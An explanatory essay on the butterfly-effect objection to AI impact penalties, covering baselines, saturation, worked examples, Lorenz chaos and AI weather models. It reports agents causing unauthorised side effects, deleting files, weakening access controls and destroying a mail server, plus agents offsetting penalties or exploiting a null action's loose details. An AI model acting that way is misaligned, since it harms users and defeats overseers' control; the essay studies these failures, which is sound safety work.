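# The butterfly effect as an objection to AI impact measures

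## What is an impact measure, and why penalise change at all?

An impact measure is a number for how much an artificial agent's behaviour changes the world. Researchers in AI safety have proposed subtracting this number, suitably weighted, from the agent's score on its task, so that the agent has a reason to do the task without disturbing much else. One objection comes from the butterfly effect, the growth of a very small disturbance into a large difference in later events, as happens in the weather. If almost any act eventually alters almost everything in detail, a penalty on change seems to apply equally to all acts, so it no longer guides the agent towards the careful ones.

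The problem is side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example that later work keeps returning to. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can write down the full list in advance. An objective that mentions only the box gives zero value to everything else, so the robot will sacrifice any of it to finish slightly sooner.

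Real software agents now produce the same pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 frontier language models, tested on 201 simulated office tasks, caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent did what the user had asked. Ambiguous instructions account for part of this, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks that contained a structural trap and no ambiguity. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a coding agent that finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. A user who sees that the job is done may not look further. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one agent destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, which also cut its owner off from the mail.

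A designer can penalise change itself instead of extending the list of forbidden damage. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to help. First, people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. Second, many tasks share the same side effects to avoid (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one general penalty might serve for many jobs. They also note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The penalty is a stand-in for harm to others, which is much harder to specify.

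### The task score and the penalty

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The *agent* makes the decisions, and here it is the robot. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the box is and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number for how good that step was. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Because outcomes can depend on chance, designers judge a policy by its *expected value*, the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A shortcut that earns 10 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 9.

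The idea of a penalty on change is older than the vase. Stuart Armstrong set it out in 2012 in a blog post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, which asked readers for tools to make it rigorous. He returned to it about a year later in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a title that plays on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the same idea, "domesticity". The standard formula comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that later authors usually cite under 2017:

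U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's score on its task, R is the penalty (the impact measure), and the weight μ sets how many task points the agent loses per unit of impact. The agent tries to maximise U.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a maximum that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, but they leave R unbounded. If u rose by one with every paperclip without limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any amount of disruption. Armstrong's 2012 paperclip-maker therefore gained nothing from clips beyond the first thousand. No plan can then score more than 1,000 − μR, and doing nothing scores roughly zero, so any plan with R above 1,000/μ is worse than doing nothing.

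A penalty is used instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette, however much the owner wanted it. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh breaking the eggs, while saving a little time does not outweigh breaking the vase.

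### Change compared with what?

R combines two design decisions, which Krakovna and colleagues separated. One is the *baseline*, the course of events used for comparison. The other is the *deviation measure*, the rule that assigns a number to the difference between the actual state and the baseline state. A designer can make each choice independently, and the two can go wrong in different ways.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the world also changes by itself and the agent would resist those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues later demonstrated the problem in a small grid simulation of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the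 dish. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with two of the three deviation measures tested took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it.

The *inaction baseline* replaces the past with the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing all along. The customer eats the sushi in that hypothetical too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. The vase is broken in the hypothetical, so rescuing it creates a lasting deviation. The agent can remove the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, and agents in the simulation did it under several of the penalties. Armstrong and Levinstein use a related but stricter baseline, the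 world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI stayed off" is a real possibility with its own probability.

The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Alexander Turner and co-authors, is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on, recalculated at every step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so there is nothing to offset, and every penalty with this baseline passed the vase test. Because putting a vase on a moving belt does no immediate damage, the comparison also has to simulate what follows with and without that action, keeping the agent idle, until the vase breaks in one simulation and not in the other.

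The weakness of this baseline is that it doesn't account for the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up, but has not yet added the safety systems. If the agent does nothing from now on, the plant will release radiation. The release is therefore part of the baseline, and adding the safety systems counts as a departure from it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a similar case in which an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open front door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that would permit closing the door without also rewarding the agent for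 undoing its own task.

Inaction may not even be safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that stops steering on a highway will crash. The crash also distorts a measure that compares the agent's actions with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

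### Putting a number on the difference

The simplest deviation measure is a *state-difference measure*, which scores the distance between the resulting world state and the baseline state. Take a room described by five variables with two values each: the box (at A or at B), the vase (whole or broken), the door (shut or open), the lamp (on or off) and an ice cube in a glass (frozen or melted). Each variable starts at the first value listed. The distance between two states is the number of variables that differ between them. The ice will melt by itself before the job is finished. Let the delivery be worth 1 point by the direct route through the vase and 0.9 by the detour, and let μ be 0.2.

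| What the robot does | Task score u | R from starting state | U | R from inaction | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks straight through the vase | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Goes round the vase | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Puts the glass in a freezer, then goes round | 0.85 | 1 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.45 |

With the inaction baseline, the robot goes round the vase, as it should, but with the starting state as baseline it first rescues the ice cube. The penalty's weight, μ, matters as much as the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the robot breaks the vase if μ is below 0.1, because one more unit of impact lowers its score less than the detour does, and it never moves if μ is above 0.9. Someone has to find a value in between, for a world with many more than five variables. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight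 with one that is adjusted while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

Two oddities in the table come only from how the room is described. Moving the glass added nothing to R because the glass's position is not one of the five variables. Breaking the vase added exactly as much to R as switching off the lamp would have. Amodei and colleagues warned of this problem with the example of a spinning fan, which can be represented as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one. A longer list of variables captures more damage, but also more change that nobody cares about. How coarse the description should be is a large, separate question.

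Krakovna and colleagues tested a deviation measure that depends only on how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, not on how many variables have changed. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. They tried it in an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) where the agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner for good or, by a slightly longer path, to a place from which it can push the box back. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner, whichever baseline was used. A penalty is *saturated* when it has reached its maximum for every available action. It still lowers the agent's score but no longer distinguishes between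 actions. The measures Krakovna and colleagues preferred, and later ones built on attainable utility, instead compare what the agent could still bring about from the current state and from the baseline state.

### Baselines in current work

Inaction remains the usual reference point. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews the same three baselines and adopts the stepwise one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), inaction is a symbolic action that leaves the state unchanged. It is used only to calculate the penalty, and the agent cannot choose it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, outcome minus a weight times a harm rate, but measures harm against a reference action. This can be an action fixed beforehand or the one an existing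 policy would have taken. For a patient facing surgery, it might be a less invasive treatment.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring software agents, uses a narrower comparison. It measures each action against a null action, but only on external items that a contract names, such as ledgers, databases and security permissions. This makes the calculation manageable, but it again requires a list of items, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

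Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead use the value of the no-agent world as the line between helping and hurting. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that line, but its performance is far from catastrophic. They note that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure and restrain change, not to judge whether the outcome was better or worse. In their no-agent world, people go on acting, usually for the better, and its value includes those later improvements. A harder case arises when using the AI changes what would happen without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) takes as its baseline a person deciding without the AI adviser, which one could in principle observe. But unaided skill declines with disuse, so the longer the person relies on the adviser, the more their actual unaided decisions would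 differ from those the formula assumes.

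## What does the butterfly-effect objection say?

The robot in the room with the vase can leave things alone. If it goes round the vase, the vase stays whole and the lamp stays on, just as they would have if the robot had never moved. The butterfly-effect objection starts from the fact that much of the real world is not like this. A moving robot pushes air aside and gives off heat, and eventually the weather is different from what it would have been, whichever route the robot took. In steps, the argument runs:

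1. Every act disturbs the agent's surroundings at least slightly, compared with the baseline.
2. Parts of the world are chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until they are as large as the system allows.
3. So, after enough time, every act leaves the world at nearly the same distance from the baseline, close to the largest distance possible.
4. So a penalty based on that distance is nearly the same for every act, and it cannot rank a careful act above a careless one.

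The distances end up nearly equal because exponential growth soon outweighs any difference in the size of the original disturbance. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted in a 1972 talk that errors in forecasting low-pressure weather systems tend to double about every three days. At that rate, an act that disturbs the air a thousand times as much as another is only ten doublings ahead, or about a month. Once both disturbances have grown as large as they can, the distance from the baseline no longer shows which act disturbed the air less.

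The last step follows from the agent's objective, which is to maximise U = u − μR. If R is the same for two acts, their U values differ only by the difference in their task scores, so the agent ranks them as if there were no penalty. If the two values of R differ by a small amount ε, the penalty can reverse the ranking only when the task scores differ by less than με.

The penalty is then saturated, as it was when an agent pushed the box into the corner in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues. The same measure was also saturated in their sushi restaurant when the starting state was the baseline. The agent correctly left the sushi alone there, but only because an agent with no penalty has little reason to touch the dish. Irreversible changes caused the saturation in both cases. According to the butterfly-effect objection, chaos would cause it almost everywhere.

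### Touching everything and changing everything

The objection has a qualitative form that does not depend on chaos. Suppose a designer measures impact by counting how many things an act affects, however slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that even a twitch of the thumb has a gravitational effect that will eventually reach atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Armstrong made a similar point in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, using a plant in his back garden. If the plant had been of another species, he wrote, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. The same would be true if he had merely thought of the plant's right name instead of a wrong one. The count would therefore be the same for all acts, because every act affects everything in its future.

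A designer can respond by measuring how much each thing changes. The thumb's pull on a distant atom is so weak that it adds almost nothing to the total, while flattening a house adds a lot. This answers the qualitative form of the objection. The quantitative form is that this repair fails wherever small changes grow. In a chaotic system, the thumb and the demolition both eventually displace the air about as much as it can be displaced. This version does depend on the second premise, and also on the delay before the measure compares the two worlds.

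Armstrong and Levinstein describe a "fundamental challenge" of low impact that has two components. The first is that particles end up in different places. This is harmless, since nobody minds if the US president's atoms are a little to the left of where they would have been. The second is that chaotic processes can turn a trivial difference into an important one. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should still count as low impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close. But a measure that simply compares the two resulting worlds would count the different president as part of the AI's impact.

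In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) give an example in which someone lifts a finger, the weather changes, and a couple conceive a child a few seconds later than they would have. The child has a different genetic makeup, and world history then takes a different course. Naiff and Goel therefore distinguish two problems. The first is deciding which changes matter to people, and a designer could deal with rearranged atoms by leaving atoms out of the description of the world. The second is chaotic divergence, which can remain even then because any sensible description would include storms and children.

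### Cooling a data centre

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, included a case called "Chaotic Weather" in a collection of tests for impact penalties. In it, an AI has to cool a data centre on Earth, where almost any action will shift nearly every molecule in the atmosphere. The designer wants the AI to cool the building normally, but it could also do nothing or bring about a new ice age. The ice age would cool the building more efficiently and change the positions and momenta of the air molecules by the same amount as normal cooling.

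Filan gave no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Normal cooling is worth 8 points and the ice age 10. Doing nothing matches the baseline, so its penalty is 0. The other two options each have the maximum penalty of 100.

| Option | Task score u | Penalty R | U at μ = 0.05 | U at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cools normally | 8 | 100 | 3 | −12 |
| Starts an ice age | 10 | 100 | 5 | −10 |

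At the lower weight the AI starts an ice age, and at the higher weight it does nothing. The AI switches at μ = 0.1, where 100 units of penalty subtract exactly the 10 points that the ice age earns. No value of μ makes the AI choose normal cooling, because the penalty lowers both options' scores by the same amount, leaving normal cooling 2 points below the ice age at every weight.

The two penalties do not have to be exactly equal for this to happen. Keep the ice age at 100 and let the penalty for normal cooling vary:

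| Penalty for normal cooling | Weights μ at which the AI cools normally |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.02 to 8 |
| 20 | 0.025 to 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 70 | about 0.067 to 0.114 |
| 80 or more | none |

With a penalty that works as intended (the top row), the designer can be wrong about μ by a factor of several hundred and still get a well-behaved machine. The range of workable values narrows as the penalties approach each other. It disappears at 80, well before they are equal, because normal cooling earns 80% of the ice age's task score. A moderate option can win only if it earns more task score per unit of penalty than the drastic option does. So the objection works if chaos compresses the penalties more than the task scores, even if saturation is imperfect.

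### Paralysis or permissiveness

The objection thus predicts two opposite failures. The agent either never acts (paralysis) or acts as if there were no penalty (permissiveness). Which failure occurs depends first on how the formula scores doing nothing, and then on the size of μ.

If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, then doing nothing has a penalty of exactly zero and every other option has the maximum penalty. The agent will therefore act only for a task score above the penalty weight, μ, times that maximum. A high weight keeps it idle, while a low one lets it act with little restraint. Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about environments that are highly sensitive to what the agent does. The agent stays idle unless the weight is small, in which case the penalty may fail to prevent side effects. They argue that recalculating the baseline at each step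 does not help, because the world in which the agent acts now and the world in which it waits diverge in the same way.

The result is different if even an idle agent departs from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. An AI that is on but idle still uses electricity and warms the air around it, so the weather in its world eventually diverges too. A measure of the actual difference between the two worlds would therefore give doing nothing a penalty of 100 as well. The ice age would then score 10 points more than doing nothing and 2 more than normal cooling, whatever the weight μ, so a designer could not get even a harmless, useless machine by raising μ. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box to reduce the differences its presence makes. In response to a similar suggestion, a commenter on Armstrong's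 2012 post said that the butterfly effect would spread from a sealed box too.

The same commenter doubted that paralysis would be a safe failure. An agent that may only take its null action will always take it, but the definition of that action has to leave some details open, such as the exact timing of the agent's display or the radiation from its circuits. The agent could adjust those details to serve its other goals while still taking the null action as defined.

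Lindner and colleagues add that sensitivity does not always matter. If the environment changes drastically only in response to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon the agent carries, then a penalty that forbids those actions still allows ordinary work. Sensitivity becomes a problem when the environment responds this way to actions that nearly every task requires, such as moving about, as the atmosphere seems to.

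A designer might hope to find the right weight by starting with a very high μ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and that the next step could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Smaller steps reduce that risk if a safe range exists, but the data-centre case has none. The agent there does nothing while μ is above 0.1 and starts an ice age once μ falls below it.

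Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this worse possibility too, and write that there may be "no safe range for μ". Their reason concerns people's reactions more than the weather. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done something, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy and the later development of AI. If the AI can foresee such effects, almost any useful act has a large penalty.

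### A failure that may appear late

Yudkowsky also warned that a saturated penalty might not be saturated during testing. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI itself calculates R, using its own estimates of what will happen. The penalty therefore depends on the AI's understanding of the world, which can change even if the formula doesn't.

The data-centre AI might begin with a crude causal model, in which only a few arrows lead from each action to its consequences. Normal cooling uses some electricity and warms the air behind the building, so the AI gives it a penalty of 1. An ice age affects everything in the model, so it gets a penalty of 100. At μ = 0.05, normal cooling scores 7.95 and the ice age scores 5. At μ = 0.2, they score 7.8 and −10. The AI cools the building normally in both cases, and its designers conclude that the penalty works.

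Later the AI acquires a better model and learns that all its actions alter the whole atmosphere. The penalty for normal cooling rises from 1 to 100. At μ = 0.2 the AI now stops working, and the designers find out that something is wrong. At μ = 0.05 it starts an ice age. The designers could not have predicted from the earlier tests which would happen, because the two weights had produced the same behaviour. Yudkowsky worried in particular that the change might come only after the AI had become too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

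Armstrong's 2012 post distinguishes two ways of calculating the difference an AI makes. The AI can estimate how likely each outcome is with and without its action and subtract one probability from the other, or it can estimate directly how far apart the two worlds will be. The direct method, he wrote, "has problem with chaos". If he suspects that switching on the AI will cause a hurricane in a different place, he knows that the difference between the worlds is large even if he can't tell where the hurricane will strike. Under the direct method, an AI therefore needs to know only that weather is chaotic for its penalty to saturate, even if it can't forecast the weather with superhuman skill. Subtracting probabilities may avoid this, since an AI that can't tell where the storm will go may assign nearly the same probabilities either way.

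Keeping the AI ignorant is not an attractive solution. Lindner and colleagues agree that the problem gets worse as an agent gets better at predicting detailed consequences, for example with a powerful physics engine, but an agent also needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects. They also point out that an advanced system may benefit from changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then no longer control how detailed that representation is.

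The warning is an argument about a hypothetical agent, but it points to a gap in the usual tests. Krakovna and colleagues tested their agents in worlds of a few squares and gave them a perfect model for predicting what inaction would lead to. An agent in such a world has no hidden consequences to discover, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent that keeps learning would behave.

### Which premises can a designer reject?

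Two of the assumptions are claims about the world. One, that every physical act disturbs its surroundings, is hard to dispute. The other is that the disturbance then grows to the largest possible size, which researchers have to test for each kind of system. Evidence about the weather does not automatically apply to elections or markets, and even for the weather, the speed of growth matters.

The step to "nearly the same distance from the baseline" also depends on which variables the designer chooses to include in the distance and when to measure it. Rearranging the air doesn't change a measure that records only whether the vase is whole, unless the air later affects the vase.

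A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested putting the AI in a well-insulated box and applying the penalty only to the world outside the box during the next hour. An error that doubles every three days grows by only about 1% in an hour (errors in individual clouds grow faster), so disturbances have much less time to reach the ceiling. However, the penalty would not cover harm that begins after the hour, and the commenter, too, questioned how much anyone could safely do with so limited a system.

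The designer also chooses what the measure compares. The objection is strongest when the measure compares what actually happens with the one course of events that would have followed from inaction. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated environments for studying side effects, rejects a single inaction state as a baseline because it "isn't applicable in chaotic environments", and instead uses the whole range of states that inaction could lead to. Naiff and Goel similarly propose counting only predictable impact, because people who talk informally about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that were foreseeable to some degree.

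Finally, the designer can stop treating all changes as equally bad. Lindner and colleagues observe that people usually don't mind if an agent alters the weather by moving around but would mind if it caused a hurricane, even though both can result from the same chaotic dynamics. A measure that penalized hurricanes heavily and shifted clouds not at all would separate some of the acts that a plain distance measure treats alike. But it would have to include information about what people value. Victoria Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. If she is right, designers would have to give up on a neutral measure of change even in a world without chaos. They would then have to write down what the agent should not disturb, which is a smaller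 version of the task the penalty was supposed to spare them.

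## How do small disturbances grow, and what do they leave unchanged?

Lorenz discovered the effect by accident in 1961, while running a weather model with a dozen variables (Campbell 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*). He re-entered one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the model produced completely different weather. The butterfly-effect objection assumes that real systems behave like this, and that the difference keeps growing until the size of the original act no longer matters.

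### Lorenz's three equations

In 1963 Lorenz published a much smaller model. It describes a layer of fluid with a heat source underneath, so that warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again. Three numbers make up the state. The speed and direction of the overturning is x, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid is y, and z measures how far the temperature departs from an even decline with height. They change as follows:

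dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The constants σ and β depend on the fluid and the shape of the circulation, and ρ depends on the strength of the heating. The standard settings are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always lead to the same future.

Now start two copies of the system a tiny distance δ₀ apart. On average the distance grows exponentially:

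δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

The rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Formally, it is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as first δ₀ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. Neighbouring states separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. At the standard settings λ is about 0.9 per unit of time, so the distance doubles every 0.77 units.

An error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.9 units, or about 15. A forecaster who measured the starting state a million times more precisely would gain about 15 more. Each tenfold improvement adds only about 2.6 units, but with enough precision the forecaster could predict as far ahead as she liked.

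The growth stops because the state cannot leave a bounded region. The variable x, for example, stays roughly between −20 and 20. The system settles onto a set of states called its *attractor*. Once the two copies are as far apart as two states picked at random from the attractor, the distance between them stops growing on average. An initial error of one thousandth reaches this distance about 8 time units before an error of one millionth does.

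In the same equations with weaker heating (ρ = 0.5), the fluid comes to rest from any starting state, and a small disturbance eventually halves about every 1.5 time units. Disturbances also fade in many everyday systems, such as a pendulum with friction after a push, or a room with a thermostat after an oven is briefly opened. A state-difference measure would work well enough in these systems, because the effects of a push fade whether it was careless or careful, while a broken vase stays broken.

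### A flow with many scales

The atmosphere has far more than three variables, and they describe motion at very different scales. Campbell reports that the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer likens weather to Russian dolls. A low-pressure system 1,000 kilometres wide contains thunderclouds of 100 kilometres, which contain smaller clouds with turbulent eddies, and so on down. In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that there may be a finite limit to how far ahead a flow with many scales of motion can be predicted, however small the initial error.

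The argument depends on small eddies changing faster than large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon spreads to the next size up, and from there to the next. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from eddies of 500 kilometres to eddies of 1,000 (an invented figure), and that each halving of the size multiplies the time by 0.63, the ratio in the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence. The total time to reach 1,000 kilometres is then 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 and so on. The terms shrink so quickly that the sum never exceeds about 13.5 days, however small the eddies where the error starts.

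| Largest eddies with an error at the start | Days until the error reaches 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 5.0 |
| 250 km | 8.1 |
| 125 km | 10.1 |
| about 30 km | 12.2 |
| about 1 km | 13.4 |
| about 1 m | 13.5 |

Observing the air every metre instead of every kilometre extends the forecast range by about three hours. If every halving of the spacing added another 5 days, there would be no limit to how far ahead the weather could be forecast. Whether there is a limit therefore depends on how fast the small eddies are and how strongly they affect the large ones. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites recent criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out relevant processes, including friction, and is a poor basis for estimating the limit.

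Some meteorologists, including Selz and Craig (2026) in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit. By their definition, the three equations of 1963 are sensitive to their starting state but have no butterfly effect. The objection to impact measures requires only this sensitivity, but the finite limit strengthens the objection because the size of an act then matters even less.

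### How long does it take in the atmosphere?

Following earlier simulations, Selz and Craig describe three stages of growth. A tiny disturbance first grows in storm clouds and heavy rain, and within 6 to 12 hours it has completely rearranged the clouds. The differences then spread outwards in waves and affect the larger winds. Finally, they grow to the size of whole weather systems and of the planet, which takes about two weeks.

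The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim trace it to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Newer estimates are somewhat longer. One study they cite puts the limit on forecasts outside the tropics at about 15 days if forecasters could cut their starting errors tenfold. In simulations fine enough to represent storm clouds, errors level off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

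Selz and Craig (2023) explain in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that today's measurement errors are large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems. Growth from the small scales would take over only if those errors fell to 10–20% of their present size, so the smallest scales do not yet set the limit on ordinary forecasts.

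An agent's act is a much smaller disturbance than a measurement error, so the faster growth applies to it. Even the slower growth is quicker than Lorenz estimated in 1972, when he put the doubling time at three days. Vonich and Hakim give about one day for physics-based models. At that rate, if one act disturbs the air a thousand times as much as another, its effects reach a given size about ten days earlier, since a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. At Lorenz's rate, the lead would be about a month. For very small disturbances, it is shorter than ten days. Selz and Craig expected that in the physics-based simulations of 2023, shrinking a tiny initial error further would hardly reduce the differences a few days later, because the smaller error would grow faster at first.

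Some researchers doubt that a real butterfly can start this process. Campbell quotes the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr., who says that a flap cannot lead to a tornado "under any circumstances", and the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen, who calls the butterfly a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved. The simulations do not settle the question, because their finest grid has points 2.5 kilometres apart and their "tiny" disturbances, though a thousandth the size of present measurement errors, cover the whole globe. The doubt matters less for the objection to impact measures, since a data centre gives off heat day and night.

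### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models at forecasts of up to about ten days, but small errors grow much more slowly in at least one of them. In 2023 Selz and Craig ran that network, Pangu-Weather, and a physics-based model, ICON, several times each from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. In ICON the differences grew very fast within hours. In Pangu-Weather the energy of the wind differences only tripled in three days, and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's. If Pangu-Weather is right about this, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

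Their 2026 study tested six AI models of different designs, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast initial growth. In the others, the fast growth came from numerical noise and sometimes depended on the type of processor running the model. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors moved towards larger scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast growth at small scales poorly.

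Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the failure to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a simple artificial system with slow and fast variables. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. One trained on the full data showed rapid error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. When they ran the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather continuously, butterfly-like growth appeared, but useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The networks that lack the effect are still chaotic, with errors that grow exponentially at a steady rate, as in Lorenz's 1963 equations.

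If an agent computed its own penalty using a world model like Pangu-Weather, it would forecast next week's weather well but greatly underestimate its own effect on that weather. Designers could not infer from accurate forecasts that the model had learned how small disturbances grow. A later model with finer data might also raise the penalty for every act at once, as in the data-centre example.

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit also comes from a neural network. Vonich and Hakim took past forecasts by GraphCast, another AI model, for 732 starting times in 2020, and used the weather that followed to adjust each starting state step by step until the forecast fitted better. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in a subset that they tuned over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They argued that such starting states should not exist if small-scale errors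 ruined every forecast after two weeks.

However, the adjusted states might have been compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed them to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), tested this. Tuning the model's internal weights without changing the starting state reduced the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from tuning the starting state. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they cannot tell real forecast skill from overfitting.

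The two-week limit is therefore uncertain, but it has not been refuted. A limit of five weeks would make no difference to an impact measure that compares the two worlds years ahead, but it would matter to a designer who wanted to compare them after a few days, before the disturbances had reached full size.

### What stays the same

Chaos makes individual states unpredictable, but it can leave the frequencies of events unchanged. For example, a system might start with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part, so 0.4729... becomes 0.729... and then 0.29... after two steps. Two numbers that agree in their first six decimals may differ in the first decimal after six steps. But if someone picks the starting number at random, with all values equally likely, the chance that the first decimal is 7 is one in ten at the start and after every step.

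This even spread of values is an *invariant distribution*, a set of probabilities for the states that the system's own motion leaves unchanged. The toy system also forgets where it began. Learning that the first digit was 4 tells nobody what the second digit is. *Mixing* is the general form of this forgetting. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a paper in the philosophy of science, states it as follows, where A is a range of starting states and B is any event of interest:

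P(B at time t, given A at time 0) → P(B) as t → ∞

The usual illustration is a drop of ink in a glass of water. Neighbouring particles of ink end up far apart, and the water turns the same shade no matter where the drop fell. The stretching that separates the particles also spreads the ink evenly.

Lorenz's equations give a simple example of a stable frequency. They stay the same when x and y both change sign, so over a long run at the standard settings the fluid turns in each direction half the time. Moving the starting state by a millionth will probably change which way the fluid is turning at a given moment after the errors have grown, but it won't change the fifty-fifty split.

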